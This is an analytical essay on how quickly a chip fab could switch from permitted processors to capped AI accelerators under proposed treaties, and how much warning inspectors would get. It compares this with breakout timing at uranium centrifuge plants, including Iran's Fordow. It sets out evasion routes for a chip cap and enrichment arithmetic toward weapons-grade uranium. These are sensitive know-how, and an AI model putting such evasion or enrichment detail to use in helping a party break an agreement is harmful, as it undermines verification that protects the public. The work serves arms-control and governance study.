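# How quickly a fab could switch from permitted chips to capped AI accelerators, and how much warning that would give

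## What is being timed: a cap on AI chips and the ways to break it

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models far faster than an ordinary processor. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them at a time, and only a few chip factories (fabs) in the world can make them. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed international agreements to limit how many accelerators are made worldwide. The same fabs also make processors for phones and PCs, which most of the proposals would not restrict.

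An obvious way to cheat on such an agreement is to switch a fab from permitted chips, which it may make freely, to capped accelerators, whose production the agreement limits. Suppose the owner of a fab that makes phone processors, or the government of the country where it stands, decides to do this. How many months would pass before the fab had made a useful number of accelerators, and how much of that time would be left once other governments noticed? Arms-control specialists ask much the same questions about plants that enrich uranium for power stations.

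### From design to finished chip

According to *Pax Silica*, an overview by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, US companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate chip design, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced logic chips (the ones that compute), and Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory chips. TSMC is a foundry, so it manufactures chips to its customers' designs. A foundry can use the same manufacturing process for one customer's phone processors and another's accelerators.

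Engineers first use a specialised programming language to describe what the chip should do. Design software then turns the description into a layout, a layer-by-layer drawing of every transistor and wire. The layout must follow the rules of one node, a generation of manufacturing process such as TSMC's N5 or N3, and moving it to another node means redoing much of the work. When the layout is final, the design company hands it over so that a mask shop can start. Engineers call this handover tapeout.

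A mask is a patterned plate used like a stencil to print one layer of one chip design. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, one or more per layer. Together they form a mask set, which can't be used to make any other chip.

The fab starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the film, and other machines etch material away, add new material or polish the surface flat. These steps repeat for each layer, with the transistors built first and the wiring on top. Wafers move through the fab in lots, usually of 25. Top-tier AI chips all need lithography with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), as do the newest phone processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost about 200 million dollars each according to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by the campaign group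 PauseAI. On a shared node, phone processors and accelerators go through largely the same machines, and the main difference is which masks the lithography machines hold.

At the end a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each one chip's worth of silicon. A phone processor is then nearly done: a packaging company mounts the die, tests it and ships it. An accelerator still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the logic die. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and the HBM on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step with a technique it calls CoWoS, and no competitor works at comparable scale or yield. Final testing and assembly into servers follow. So a fab that switches from phone processors to accelerators makes only the logic dies, and whoever orders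 the switch must also find memory and packaging.

### What the proposals would do about production

No agreement that caps accelerator output is in force, and only a few have been drafted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most detailed production rules. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a long halt to AI development. The draft would ban large training runs, and its Article VI covers the supply of chips. A technical body would monitor every plant that makes, or could make, AI chips, from fabrication of the logic chips and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. Production would have to stop wherever the body could not track it.

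Paragraph 7 lets the treaty's Executive Council cap the total annual production of AI chips, so that no party accumulates spare capacity that "could enable rapid breakout". The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The draft doesn't require the Council to set a cap, and it gives no figure for one. The Council acts by consensus and at first its only members are the United States and China, so both would have to agree to a cap.

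Under Paragraph 3, the technical body oversees a monitored plant's conversion to other products, and the duty to monitor ends once the conversion has been completed satisfactorily. This matters for timing because a converted fab, with the right node and an experienced workforce, is where a switch back would begin. Paragraph 1 may close this gap, because it also covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips, but Scher and colleagues leave the definition to an annex that nobody has written.

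The same annex would have to distinguish capped accelerators from permitted chips. The draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and includes neural processing units, which are one of many components in most new phone processors. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For data centres, they instead measure the computing power of a whole cluster, whatever chips it contains. That approach is harder to apply to a production limit, because a fab inspector has to classify one design at a time.

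Their commentary makes two seemingly conflicting remarks about how hard it would be to classify chips. It compares chip plants with the missile factories of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles at the gate, but acknowledges that chips are harder to classify because their exteriors reveal little about their function. A few paragraphs later, it says AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips because of their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both remarks can be true, at different stages of manufacturing. A packaged accelerator with its stacks of HBM is hard to mistake for anything else, but a wafer inside a sealed carrier looks like any other wafer. An inspector who relies on seeing the HBM therefore can't identify an accelerator until most of the manufacturing is over.

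For now, anyone who wants to break a cap has good reason to make real accelerators rather than use the permitted chips as they are. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considered the use of permitted chips for its more recent proposal, Plan A. It estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A government might conceivably commandeer that many, but not in secret. Plan A does flag a risk if production of consumer hardware heads towards twice its current level.

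Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the Scher draft. They count six that track chip production, two that include production caps, three that include fab inspections, and none that has both caps and inspections. This slightly understates what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes. They list it as having a cap but no fab inspections, but it does propose on-site inspections of fabs and their suppliers, as well as surprise audits in which inspectors would check reported chip volumes against the fab's output logs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which is not one of the eight, also links caps to inspections. Inspectors would verify that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or makes only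 authorised designs.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible. They argue that there are few enough fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers to follow every new accelerator from fabrication to installation, and that authorities could halt production outright if tracking failed. Barnett (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Closing Window* and considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips already sold.

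These judgements are less conclusive than they seem. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other. Halting production as a last resort also assumes that the authority in charge of the fab wants the halt, but that authority may be the one breaking the agreement. Their discussion of evasion at the fab stage is about secret fabs, which they reasonably consider infeasible today, rather than declared fabs that change their product. Nor does "feasible to track" tell us how soon a tracker would notice such a change. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technological hurdle to verifying that a fab has shut down, but they rate inspection of a working fab as needing significant effort before anyone could use it. An agreement that lets fabs keep making phone chips would require this harder kind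 of verification.

Newer proposals have not made the cap more precise. Barnett's list of what a regime needs includes close tracking of chip production but not an annual limit. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms-control deal between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains that computing power should keep growing while the deal holds, with measures ready in advance in case it collapses.

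Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that the United States and China might never achieve a limit that each could verify. Governments have focused on where chips go. The draft US rules described in Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) would require permission for nearly all accelerator exports but would not limit how many chips a fab makes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, likewise study ways to check the location, users and uses of exported chips, though they add that these methods could help to monitor a future agreement.

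### Starting and stopping the clock

Breakout time runs from the first step that breaks the agreement until a stated number of accelerators is working. Detection delay runs from that same step until others notice. Warning time is breakout time minus detection delay.

```
legal preparation   first breach    others notice       N accelerators work
--------------------|---------------|-------------------|
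                    |detection delay|   warning time    |
                    |<--------- breakout time --------->|
```

Other governments must confirm the evidence and carry out any response, such as sanctions or something harsher, within the warning time. If detection takes longer than the breakout, the warning time is negative, and those governments find out after the fab has made the accelerators.

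The definition of breakout time has to include the stated number, N, because one working chip is not a threat. The right N depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Breakout time is roughly L + N/r, where L is the latency (the wait until the first finished accelerator) and r is the throughput (the number finished each month after that). A bigger fab raises r but doesn't shorten L, since every wafer still has to go through every step.

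Scher and colleagues use the word breakout more broadly, for a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. The time they count therefore includes installing the finished chips and training a model. A breakout in this sense may also start with accelerators the party already owns, and they acknowledge the worry that existing chips make breakout too quick. Timing a fab's switch covers only the part of the danger that comes from new production.

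There are two ways to break the cap. Warning time is breakout time minus detection delay, and each way makes a different one of those two terms uncertain. In an open breakout, the party may expel inspectors or announce its withdrawal, and then it runs the fab as fast as it can. Detection delay is close to zero, so the warning time is nearly the whole breakout time, and the uncertainty is in how long manufacturing takes. In a covert switch, the party makes capped accelerators while appearing to comply. It may have to go slowly, perhaps by hiding a few lots among many, so its breakout time could be much longer than in an open breakout. Other governments might still get less warning, or none, if they notice late.

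Better monitoring helps against a covert switch but does little to slow an open one. Scher and colleagues accept that their detection measures do not prevent overt violations, and rely on nonproliferation and enforcement for those. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly distinguishes the risk that a deal breaks down from the risk of a covert project, and describes breakdown as the bigger and more underrated of the two. A party can also prepare covertly and then break the cap openly.

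Some of that preparation may be legal, so the starting point of the clock matters as much as the speed of the fab. Finishing a design in advance removes design work from the start of the sequence but does not shorten the later steps.

| What the party legally holds before the breach | What remains on the clock |
|---|---|
| No accelerator design | Design, tapeout, masks, wafers, memory, packaging, test |
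| A finished design for the fab's node | Tapeout, masks, wafers, memory, packaging, test |
| A mask set | Wafers, memory, packaging, test |
| A mask set and a stock of HBM | Wafers, packaging, test |

Article VI of the Scher draft would not obviously forbid any of these head starts. Monitoring begins at fabrication, and the list of monitored activities omits design and mask-making. HBM production is on the list, so a large stock of memory should attract attention, but the article sets no limit on it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international register of EUV masks and advanced design software. A mask set for an accelerator would then leave a record, which could prompt others to investigate before the breach, even if owning the masks broke no rule.

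A cap also differs from a ban because it allows some accelerators each year, so some fab is legally making them. That fab already has the design, the mask set, a working process, and suppliers of memory and packaging. To break the limit, it only has to run more wafers through masks it uses every day. A fab that has only made phone processors may have to start at the top of the table, even if it has the same node and machines.

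Even the date of the "first breach" depends on when a chip counts as produced, which Paragraph 7 does not specify when it limits annual production. If a chip counts when it passes final test, a party could fill its fab with accelerator wafers and remain in compliance until the first chip over the quota passed. Measured from that breach, the breakout would look almost instantaneous, although the work had started much earlier. If a chip counts when its wafer enters the fab, the breakout is timed from the start of production, and inspectors can object while the wafers are still unfinished.

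## The comparison case: a centrifuge plant moving to weapons-grade uranium

A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, with the same machines and the same gas, and governments have worried about this for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects such plants, has set goals for how quickly it should detect a switch. Researchers have simulated the switch, and Iran has made smaller changes of the same kind while inspectors were visiting. Nobody has similar evidence for a cap on AI chips, so the centrifuge plant is a useful comparison for a fab.

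### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The share of uranium-235 is called the assay, or enrichment level. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched.

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall. One stream of gas (the product) leaves the machine slightly richer in uranium-235, and another (the tails) leaves slightly poorer. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts the separation factor of a single machine at 1.2 to 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 1.2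 to 1.5 times as high in the product as in the tails.

Operators therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade. Each stage passes its product up to the next stage and its tails back to the previous one. More stages give a higher assay, and more machines in each stage give a larger flow. The most relevant cascade here has 164 machines in 15 stages and was a basic unit of Iran's programme. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated it with first-generation P-1 machines, which Pakistan copied from early Dutch designs.

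Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation needs the mass of the feed, product and tails (F, P and W, in kilograms) and the assay x of each:

```
V(x) = (2x - 1) * ln( x / (1 - x) )

separative work = P*V(xP) + W*V(xW) - F*V(xF)
```

Suppose a plant turns 311 kg of natural uranium into 32 kg at 3.5%, leaving 279 kg of tails at 0.4%. The separative work is 32 × 3.08 + 279 × 5.47 − 311 × 4.86, or about 113 SWU. Glaser's P-1 machine does about 2.5 SWU a year, so 45 of them would take a year to do this.

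A centrifuge plant can change its product quickly because it holds little gas. Each machine contains a few grams and passes milligrams per second, so fresh gas replaces the old in less than an hour, according to Wood and colleagues. Even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons-grade enrichment. The older gaseous-diffusion plants needed far more stages because their separation factors were at most 1.004. In Glaser's simulation, a single centrifuge adjusts to a new feed rate in about an hour, and the 164-machine cascade settles at a new enrichment level in 24 to 48 hours.

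### Two routes to 90%

Glaser compares two ways for an operator to make weapons-grade uranium in an open breakout.

Batch recycling enriches uranium in repeated passes without changing the plant's piping. The operator feeds uranium already enriched to 3.5% through the same kind of cascade again, which raises it to 16.3%. For the second pass, the operator cuts the feed from 13.5 to 4.4 milligrams per second for each machine. The slower flow reduces output but increases the separation at each stage, and the uranium comes out at 91.1%. This pass takes about four days to settle. Three cascades on the first pass can supply one on the second, so a plant with twelve cascades would use nine for the first pass and three for the second. The method is wasteful because the tails from the two passes still contain 2.0% and 7.6% uranium-235, far more than natural uranium does.

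Interconnection means re-piping some of the cascades in series, so that each supplies the next and sends its tails back for reuse. Glaser took his layout from a Pakistani design, apparently intended for Libya, that became public in a South African court case. In it, 3,936 machines enrich natural uranium to 3.5%, then 1,312 enrich it to 20%, 456 to 60% and 128 to 90%. This layout wastes very little uranium-235, but a plant that started with identical 164-machine cascades would have to rearrange about a third of its machines.

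| | Batch recycling | Interconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 3.5% uranium (2,000 machines, 5,000 SWU a year) | 107–113 kg a year | 93 kg a year |
| 3.5% uranium used per kg of product | 90 kg | 32 kg |
| Output from natural uranium (6,000 machines, 15,000 SWU a year) | 38–40 kg a year | 91 kg a year |
| Natural uranium used per kg of product | 930 kg | 280 kg |

The better route depends on what uranium the operator has stockpiled. With natural uranium, recycling does badly because most of the machines spend their time making 3.5% material that is discarded in later passes. With a large stock of 3.5% uranium, recycling is slightly faster than interconnection and needs no re-piping. It takes 45 SWU per kilogram of product, compared with 54 for interconnection. Glaser points out that this doesn't make recycling more efficient overall, since it uses up a stock that took a lot of work to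 build. That might not matter to an operator in a hurry to make one bomb.

### The time to one significant quantity

For uranium, the IAEA's "significant quantity" provides a value for N in the previous section's breakout formula, L + N/r. It is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment.

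Glaser's plant has 2,000 centrifuges and a stock of 3.5% uranium. Batch recycling yields about 110 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, so producing 28 kg takes about 93 days. The latency L is only the time the cascades need to settle, perhaps four to six days if the pass to 91% has to wait for the pass to 16%. The other rows below apply the same arithmetic to smaller and larger plants.

| First-generation machines | Switching | Producing 28 kg | Total |
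|---|---|---|---|
| 656 (the smallest arrangement, four cascades) | about 5 days | about 285 days | about 290 days |
| 2,000 | about 5 days | about 93 days | about 98 days |
| 4,000 | about 5 days | about 46 days | about 51 days |
| 8,000 | about 5 days | about 23 days | about 28 days |

Production takes almost all of the time, so doubling the number of centrifuges nearly halves the total. Inspectors can therefore get a fair estimate of the breakout time by counting centrifuges and weighing the uranium stock. Each row assumes that the operator has about 2,500 kg of 3.5% uranium ready.

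Starting from natural uranium, 6,000 centrifuges would need about 260 days to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium by recycling, or about 110 days by interconnection plus the time for re-piping. Glaser thinks it implausible that re-piping would cancel out the advantage of interconnection, even if it took several months. For a single significant quantity, though, the two methods would take equally long if re-piping took about five months.

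The machine counts are optimistic because Glaser assumes that every machine runs all the time at close to its best performance. Little public data exists to check his model against, because governments have kept centrifuge research secret since 1960. Iran's early machines did much worse than 2.5 SWU a year. Glaser calculated about 1.3 from an Iranian official's 2006 figures, and Jones (2011), in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability*, used 0.89. At that rate, the plant with 2,000 machines would take nearly nine months rather than three. Capacity in SWU is therefore a safer guide than the number of machines.

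### Why the stock matters most

Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 3.5%. To produce 1 kg at 90%, Glaser's interconnected plant starts with 311 kg of natural uranium, and reaching 3.5% removes 279 kg of that, so later stages have much less material to process.

The table below uses his figures for each step. The last column shows how long a plant with 5,000 SWU a year would take to produce 28 kg of uranium at 90%, excluding settling and re-piping.

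| Starting stock | Needed per kg at 90% | Share of the work still to do | Time for 28 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 311 kg | 100% | about 340 days |
| 3.5% | 32 kg | 32% | about 107 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 9% | about 31 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 2% | about 8 days |

Reaching 3.5%, which is normal for a civilian plant, takes 68% of the separative work. Glaser considers a breakout from natural uranium less credible because a government planning one could do most of the enrichment beforehand, as fuel production. A finished accelerator design or a mask set gives the same sort of legal head start. If the stock is already at 60%, the remaining production is so short that the few days of settling become a substantial part of the total time.

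Estimates for Iran's actual plants show the same pattern. In 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, estimated that Iran would need about five and a half months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, and about a month and a half from uranium enriched to less than 5% (*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*). In December 2024 Albright and Burkhard estimated in *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran* that Iran could turn its stock of 60% enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for four or five bombs in about a month.

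### How sure are the estimates?

Thirteen years earlier, Albright and his colleagues had disagreed with Gregory Jones about how quickly Iran could make 20 kg of highly enriched uranium by batch recycling at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Jones, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, calculated that it would take two months, while Albright and his colleagues maintained that it would take six. Jones's reply sets out both positions, but it gives his own account of his critics' case.

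Part of the dispute was about the condition of the plant. Albright's group said that centrifuges broke often and ran erratically. Jones answered that his figure of 4,600 SWU a year was Natanz's actual output, so it already reflected the breakages. Albright's group also said that Iran had used more feed than expected whenever it started up cascades. Jones calculated from the IAEA's data for Iran's pilot plant that this would add only 3.2% to the feed. Jones seems to be right on both points, and Glaser's rate for recycling gives a similar result. At that rate, 4,600 SWU a year would produce 20 kg in about 70 days, even without the small stock of 19.7% uranium that Iran already had.

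Analysts disagreed about whether cascades built to make 3.5% enriched uranium can enrich it from about 20% to 90% in one pass when the operator slows the feed. Jones relied on Glaser's simulation, which shows separative capacity falling by only 3%. Albright's group expected a large loss and cited a former IAEA official who doubted that one pass would be enough, but according to Jones, the group published no calculations.

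If the official was right, Iran would have needed two passes, the first reaching about 55%. Jones says this might double the final stage from two weeks to four, an increase he doesn't consider significant. It would also raise the amount of 19.7% uranium required from about 160 kg to 360 kg, which he accepts would have been Iran's real problem. At the production rate Jones assumes, making the extra material would lengthen his estimate from two months to roughly five. This one technical point, which nobody had tested in public, could therefore explain most of the difference between his estimate and Albright's. It also affects Glaser's estimate of 93 days, which assumes enrichment from 16.3% to 91.1% in one pass.

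Neither side thought the switch itself would take long. They disagreed about how fast the plant would produce once it had switched, and how much feed it would use. According to Jones, the difference mattered because six months leaves time for negotiation, but inspectors might not catch a two-month diversion straight away, and other governments could find out too late to stop it.

### How soon inspectors aim to notice

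IAEA inspections can't physically prevent a breakout. As Wood and colleagues explain, they are meant to deter one through timely detection, by discovering misuse early enough for governments to step in. The agency's safeguards glossary gives a goal for each type of material, roughly in line with the time needed to turn that material into bomb components:

| Material | Detection goal |
|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, not irradiated | one month |
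| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium in spent fuel | three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | one year |

These are goals for planning inspections, and the agency can inspect more often, but the one-year goal looks far too slow for a centrifuge plant. Glaser's 2,000 machines can turn 3.5% uranium into a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in just over three months. If inspectors noticed only after a year, the warning time would be about minus nine months.

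The one-month goal works better, but it gives less warning as the enrichment of the stock rises. With a stock at 3.5% and a breakout time of about 98 days, detection after a month leaves more than two months of warning. With a stock at 20%, production takes about a month, which leaves a few days of warning plus any time the operator spends on re-piping. A plant of the same size with enough 60% uranium might finish before the month was over. Wood and colleagues concluded in 2008 that rapid breakout made safeguards largely ineffective at centrifuge plants. That may be overstated, because inspectors who visit every few days can detect a change much sooner than the formal goals require, as events at Fordow showed.

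### Fordow: changing the feed and the pipes

Fordow is an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain. The equipment most relevant to this comparison was a pair of cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, a more advanced model than the P-1. In November 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would connect the two cascades and use them to enrich uranium to 60%, starting from material enriched to up to 5%. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement on 22 November. One cascade had modified pipework that made its configuration easier to change.

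Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. Later that day Iran connected the two cascades in a substantially different way, without declaring it. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The date of the switch comes from Iran, but given the earlier visit, the delay was probably no more than five days. On 23 January the agency wrote to Iran that it should have declared the change in advance, and two days later inspectors examined the new arrangement on site. The cascades were still making 60% uranium from the same feed, so Iran had broken the reporting rules but had not moved to weapons-grade.

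On 25 November 2023, inspectors noticed another change at Fordow, which Iran said it had made three days earlier. According to JNS's *IAEA Iran accelerates production of near weapons grade uranium*, the combined output of uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz rose from about 3 kg to 9 kg a month. Part of the increase was a return to earlier levels, because Iran had slowed production in the middle of the year.

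The largest jump came in December 2024, when Iran began feeding the pair of IR-6 cascades uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. According to the IAEA's report, as cited by Albright and Burkhard, the agency asked Iran on 2 December not to alter operations until inspectors had extra safeguards in place. On 3 December inspectors saw that Iran had begun preparing to install more pipework, and by 5 December the cascades were taking in the 20% uranium. Inspectors knew about this change beforehand, but Iran moved faster than they could adapt their procedures.

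The IAEA expected production of 60% uranium at Fordow to rise from 4.7 kg a month to more than 34 kg, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Albright and Burkhard got about 35 kg from an ideal-cascade calculation. They also made a more conservative estimate of 25 kg, because enriching to 60% takes a little under a quarter as much work from 20% as from 5%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) reports that Iran actually produced 31.9 kg a month over the following two months, nearly seven times the earlier rate, with the same pair of cascades.

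This is probably the best public check on breakout calculations. The actual output was closer to the ideal calculation than to the conservative one, which supports Jones's general approach rather than his critics' doubts about separative-work estimates. The result doesn't settle whether one slow pass can enrich uranium from 20% to 90%, because Fordow used interconnected cascades and enriched only to 60%.

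That rate would also use up the stock quickly. If the tails were at 5%, as Albright and Burkhard assumed in their ideal calculation, the two cascades would take in nearly 120 kg of 20% uranium a month. The six cylinders of 20% material that Iran had brought in from another site would last less than four weeks. After that, production would depend on Fordow's other cascades and any further deliveries.

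Iran never declared or openly attempted a move to 90%. Albright and Burkhard estimated that it could have adjusted the same pair of cascades to make 10 to 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month from the 20% feed, or a significant quantity in two to three months. Starting from its growing stock of 60% uranium would have been quicker. That stock had reached 274.8 kg by February 2025, enough for six weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further, according to Murphy's *Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock jumps, IAEA reports say* (2025).

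The IAEA warned in December 2024 that it couldn't assure timely detection at Fordow without more frequent and intensive inspections. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna replied that only Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied to the change. The following week, Iran accepted tougher monitoring, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*.

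### After the inspectors lost access

The short delays at Fordow depended on inspectors having access. Before June 2025 they were inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel and the United States then bombed the main nuclear sites, and Iran stopped the inspections. A second war began in February 2026.

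The IAEA has been able to learn little since. In its report of 13 November 2026, it said it can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. At the ratio in Glaser's simulation, 440.9 kg at 60% would be enough for about ten significant quantities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

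Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*, cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels near where Iran stored its 60% enriched uranium, though nobody has confirmed this.

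Seventeen months without access far exceeds the one-month detection goal. The stock alone isn't enough to estimate a breakout time, because Iran would also need working centrifuges, and nobody outside the country knows how many survived the bombing. A few hundred might be enough, since enriching 42 kg from 60% to 90% takes only about 110 SWU. Even 250 machines performing as poorly as those in Jones's estimate could do that in about six months.

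## Finding how far the permitted chip is from the capped one

An assessor can compare the permitted chip with the nearest capped accelerator and list the manufacturing steps that the fab would have to redo. This list is needed because chips have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level, which shows how much of the work towards weapons-grade material a centrifuge plant's operator has already done. A fab that already makes the accelerator's die might need only a different test program, while one that makes car chips on old machines would need new machines and perhaps a new building. The comparison has to come first because it determines which of the later steps count towards the breakout time.

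### The same die in two versions

Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, launched in 2022, show how little two products can differ. The H100, the H200 and the H20 share one die design, which TSMC makes on a process in its N5 family. The H200 pairs the H100's die with more and faster memory. Nvidia made the H20 for China and cut its performance to stay within the US export limits of 2023.

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
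|---|---|---|---|
| Active cores, out of 144 on the die | 132 | 132 | 78 |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB |

These are Nvidia's specifications, except for the H20's core count, which comes from press reports.

The Scher draft would probably cap all three chips, because they are accelerators and the draft covers chips designed primarily for AI. A cut-down version could be a permitted chip only if an agreement defined capped chips by their performance, as the export rules did.

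The three products use the same masks and are identical while the wafers are in the fab. Once a wafer is finished, a machine tests each die, and the manufacturer switches off some of the cores. Large dies often contain a few faulty cores, so even the H100 uses only 132 of its 144 cores. Chipmakers usually switch cores off permanently, by blowing fuses on the die. The manufacturer sets the amount of memory during packaging.

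Other limits are only software settings, which may be reversible. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 3060 graphics card, then lifted the limit by accident when it released a test version of the driver.

It isn't clear which kind of limit slows the H20. Its 78 cores are 59% of the H100's 132, so at full speed they would manage about 584 trillion operations per second. The H20 is rated at a quarter of that, so something other than missing cores must account for the gap, and Nvidia doesn't seem to have explained what. If the cause is a fuse, the limit is permanent once the chip is finished. If it is software, whoever controls that software might be able to make every H20 already sold about four times as fast without using a fab.

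A party that had been making the cut-down version could redirect every die that hadn't yet reached the fuse-blowing step, except those with too many faulty cores to qualify. It would need no new design or masks, and wafers that were finished but untested would need no more work in the fab. Switching from the H20 to the original H100 wouldn't take extra memory.

Packaging might not delay the switch for long either. When it emerged that the United States would grant export licences for the H200, Nvidia turned to the packaging company Amkor for the chips bound for China, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

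An agreement can easily close this route by capping every version of a die if it caps any of them. Inspectors in the fab would then need only to recognise the mask set, not predict what will happen to a die at the test stage.

### A different design on the same node

Phone and PC makers were the first big customers for TSMC's N3 process. Apple uses it for its recent iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm for the Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek for its Dimensity phone chips. In 2026 the main accelerator families are moving to it too, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3.

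In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis's own model, and the 2027 figure is a forecast that depends partly on phone makers moving to the newer N2 process. "AI" here also includes the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI data centres, so the share of capped accelerators would be smaller.

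TSMC's sales have moved in the same direction. Phones fell from 38% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2024 to 22% in the second quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, a category that includes PC processors as well as AI chips, rose from 46% to 66%. These shares cover all of TSMC's nodes, so they can't confirm the estimate for N3.

A fab can switch between such different products because every designer using a node works from the same fixed set of transistors and wires, with the same rules for laying them out. A chip design is an arrangement of these parts. TSMC describes two versions of N3, N3E and N3P, as processes for both mobile and high-performance chips.

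In a modern transistor, current runs through thin upright fins of silicon. More fins make the transistor faster but take up more space and power. N3 has a feature called FinFlex that lets designers choose among three fin arrangements for each block of a die (TSMC, 2022). An accelerator and a phone processor might use these arrangements in different proportions, but the fab makes all three with the same machines. The pattern on the masks sets the arrangement, so a fab has to change the masks when it changes products.

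The fab does have to adjust its machines, because how evenly a wafer etches or polishes depends partly on how densely the pattern covers it. Engineers tune the machines' settings, known as recipes, when they run the first lots of a new design. An accelerator may also have more wiring layers, which require more passes through the same machines. A foundry does this kind of work whenever a customer brings in a new chip.

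Die size makes a bigger difference. A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre, while the largest accelerator dies cover about 8, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any defect is roughly:

```
Y = exp(-A * D)        A = die area in cm2,  D = defects per cm2

D = 0.1 (assumed):     A = 1  ->  Y = 90%
                       A = 8  ->  Y = 45%
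```

A line that works well for phone chips could therefore spoil more than half of its accelerator dies. Designers recover many of these by building in spare cores, as Nvidia did with Hopper. The remaining losses reduce throughput but add little to the latency, because even a poor first lot should contain some working dies.

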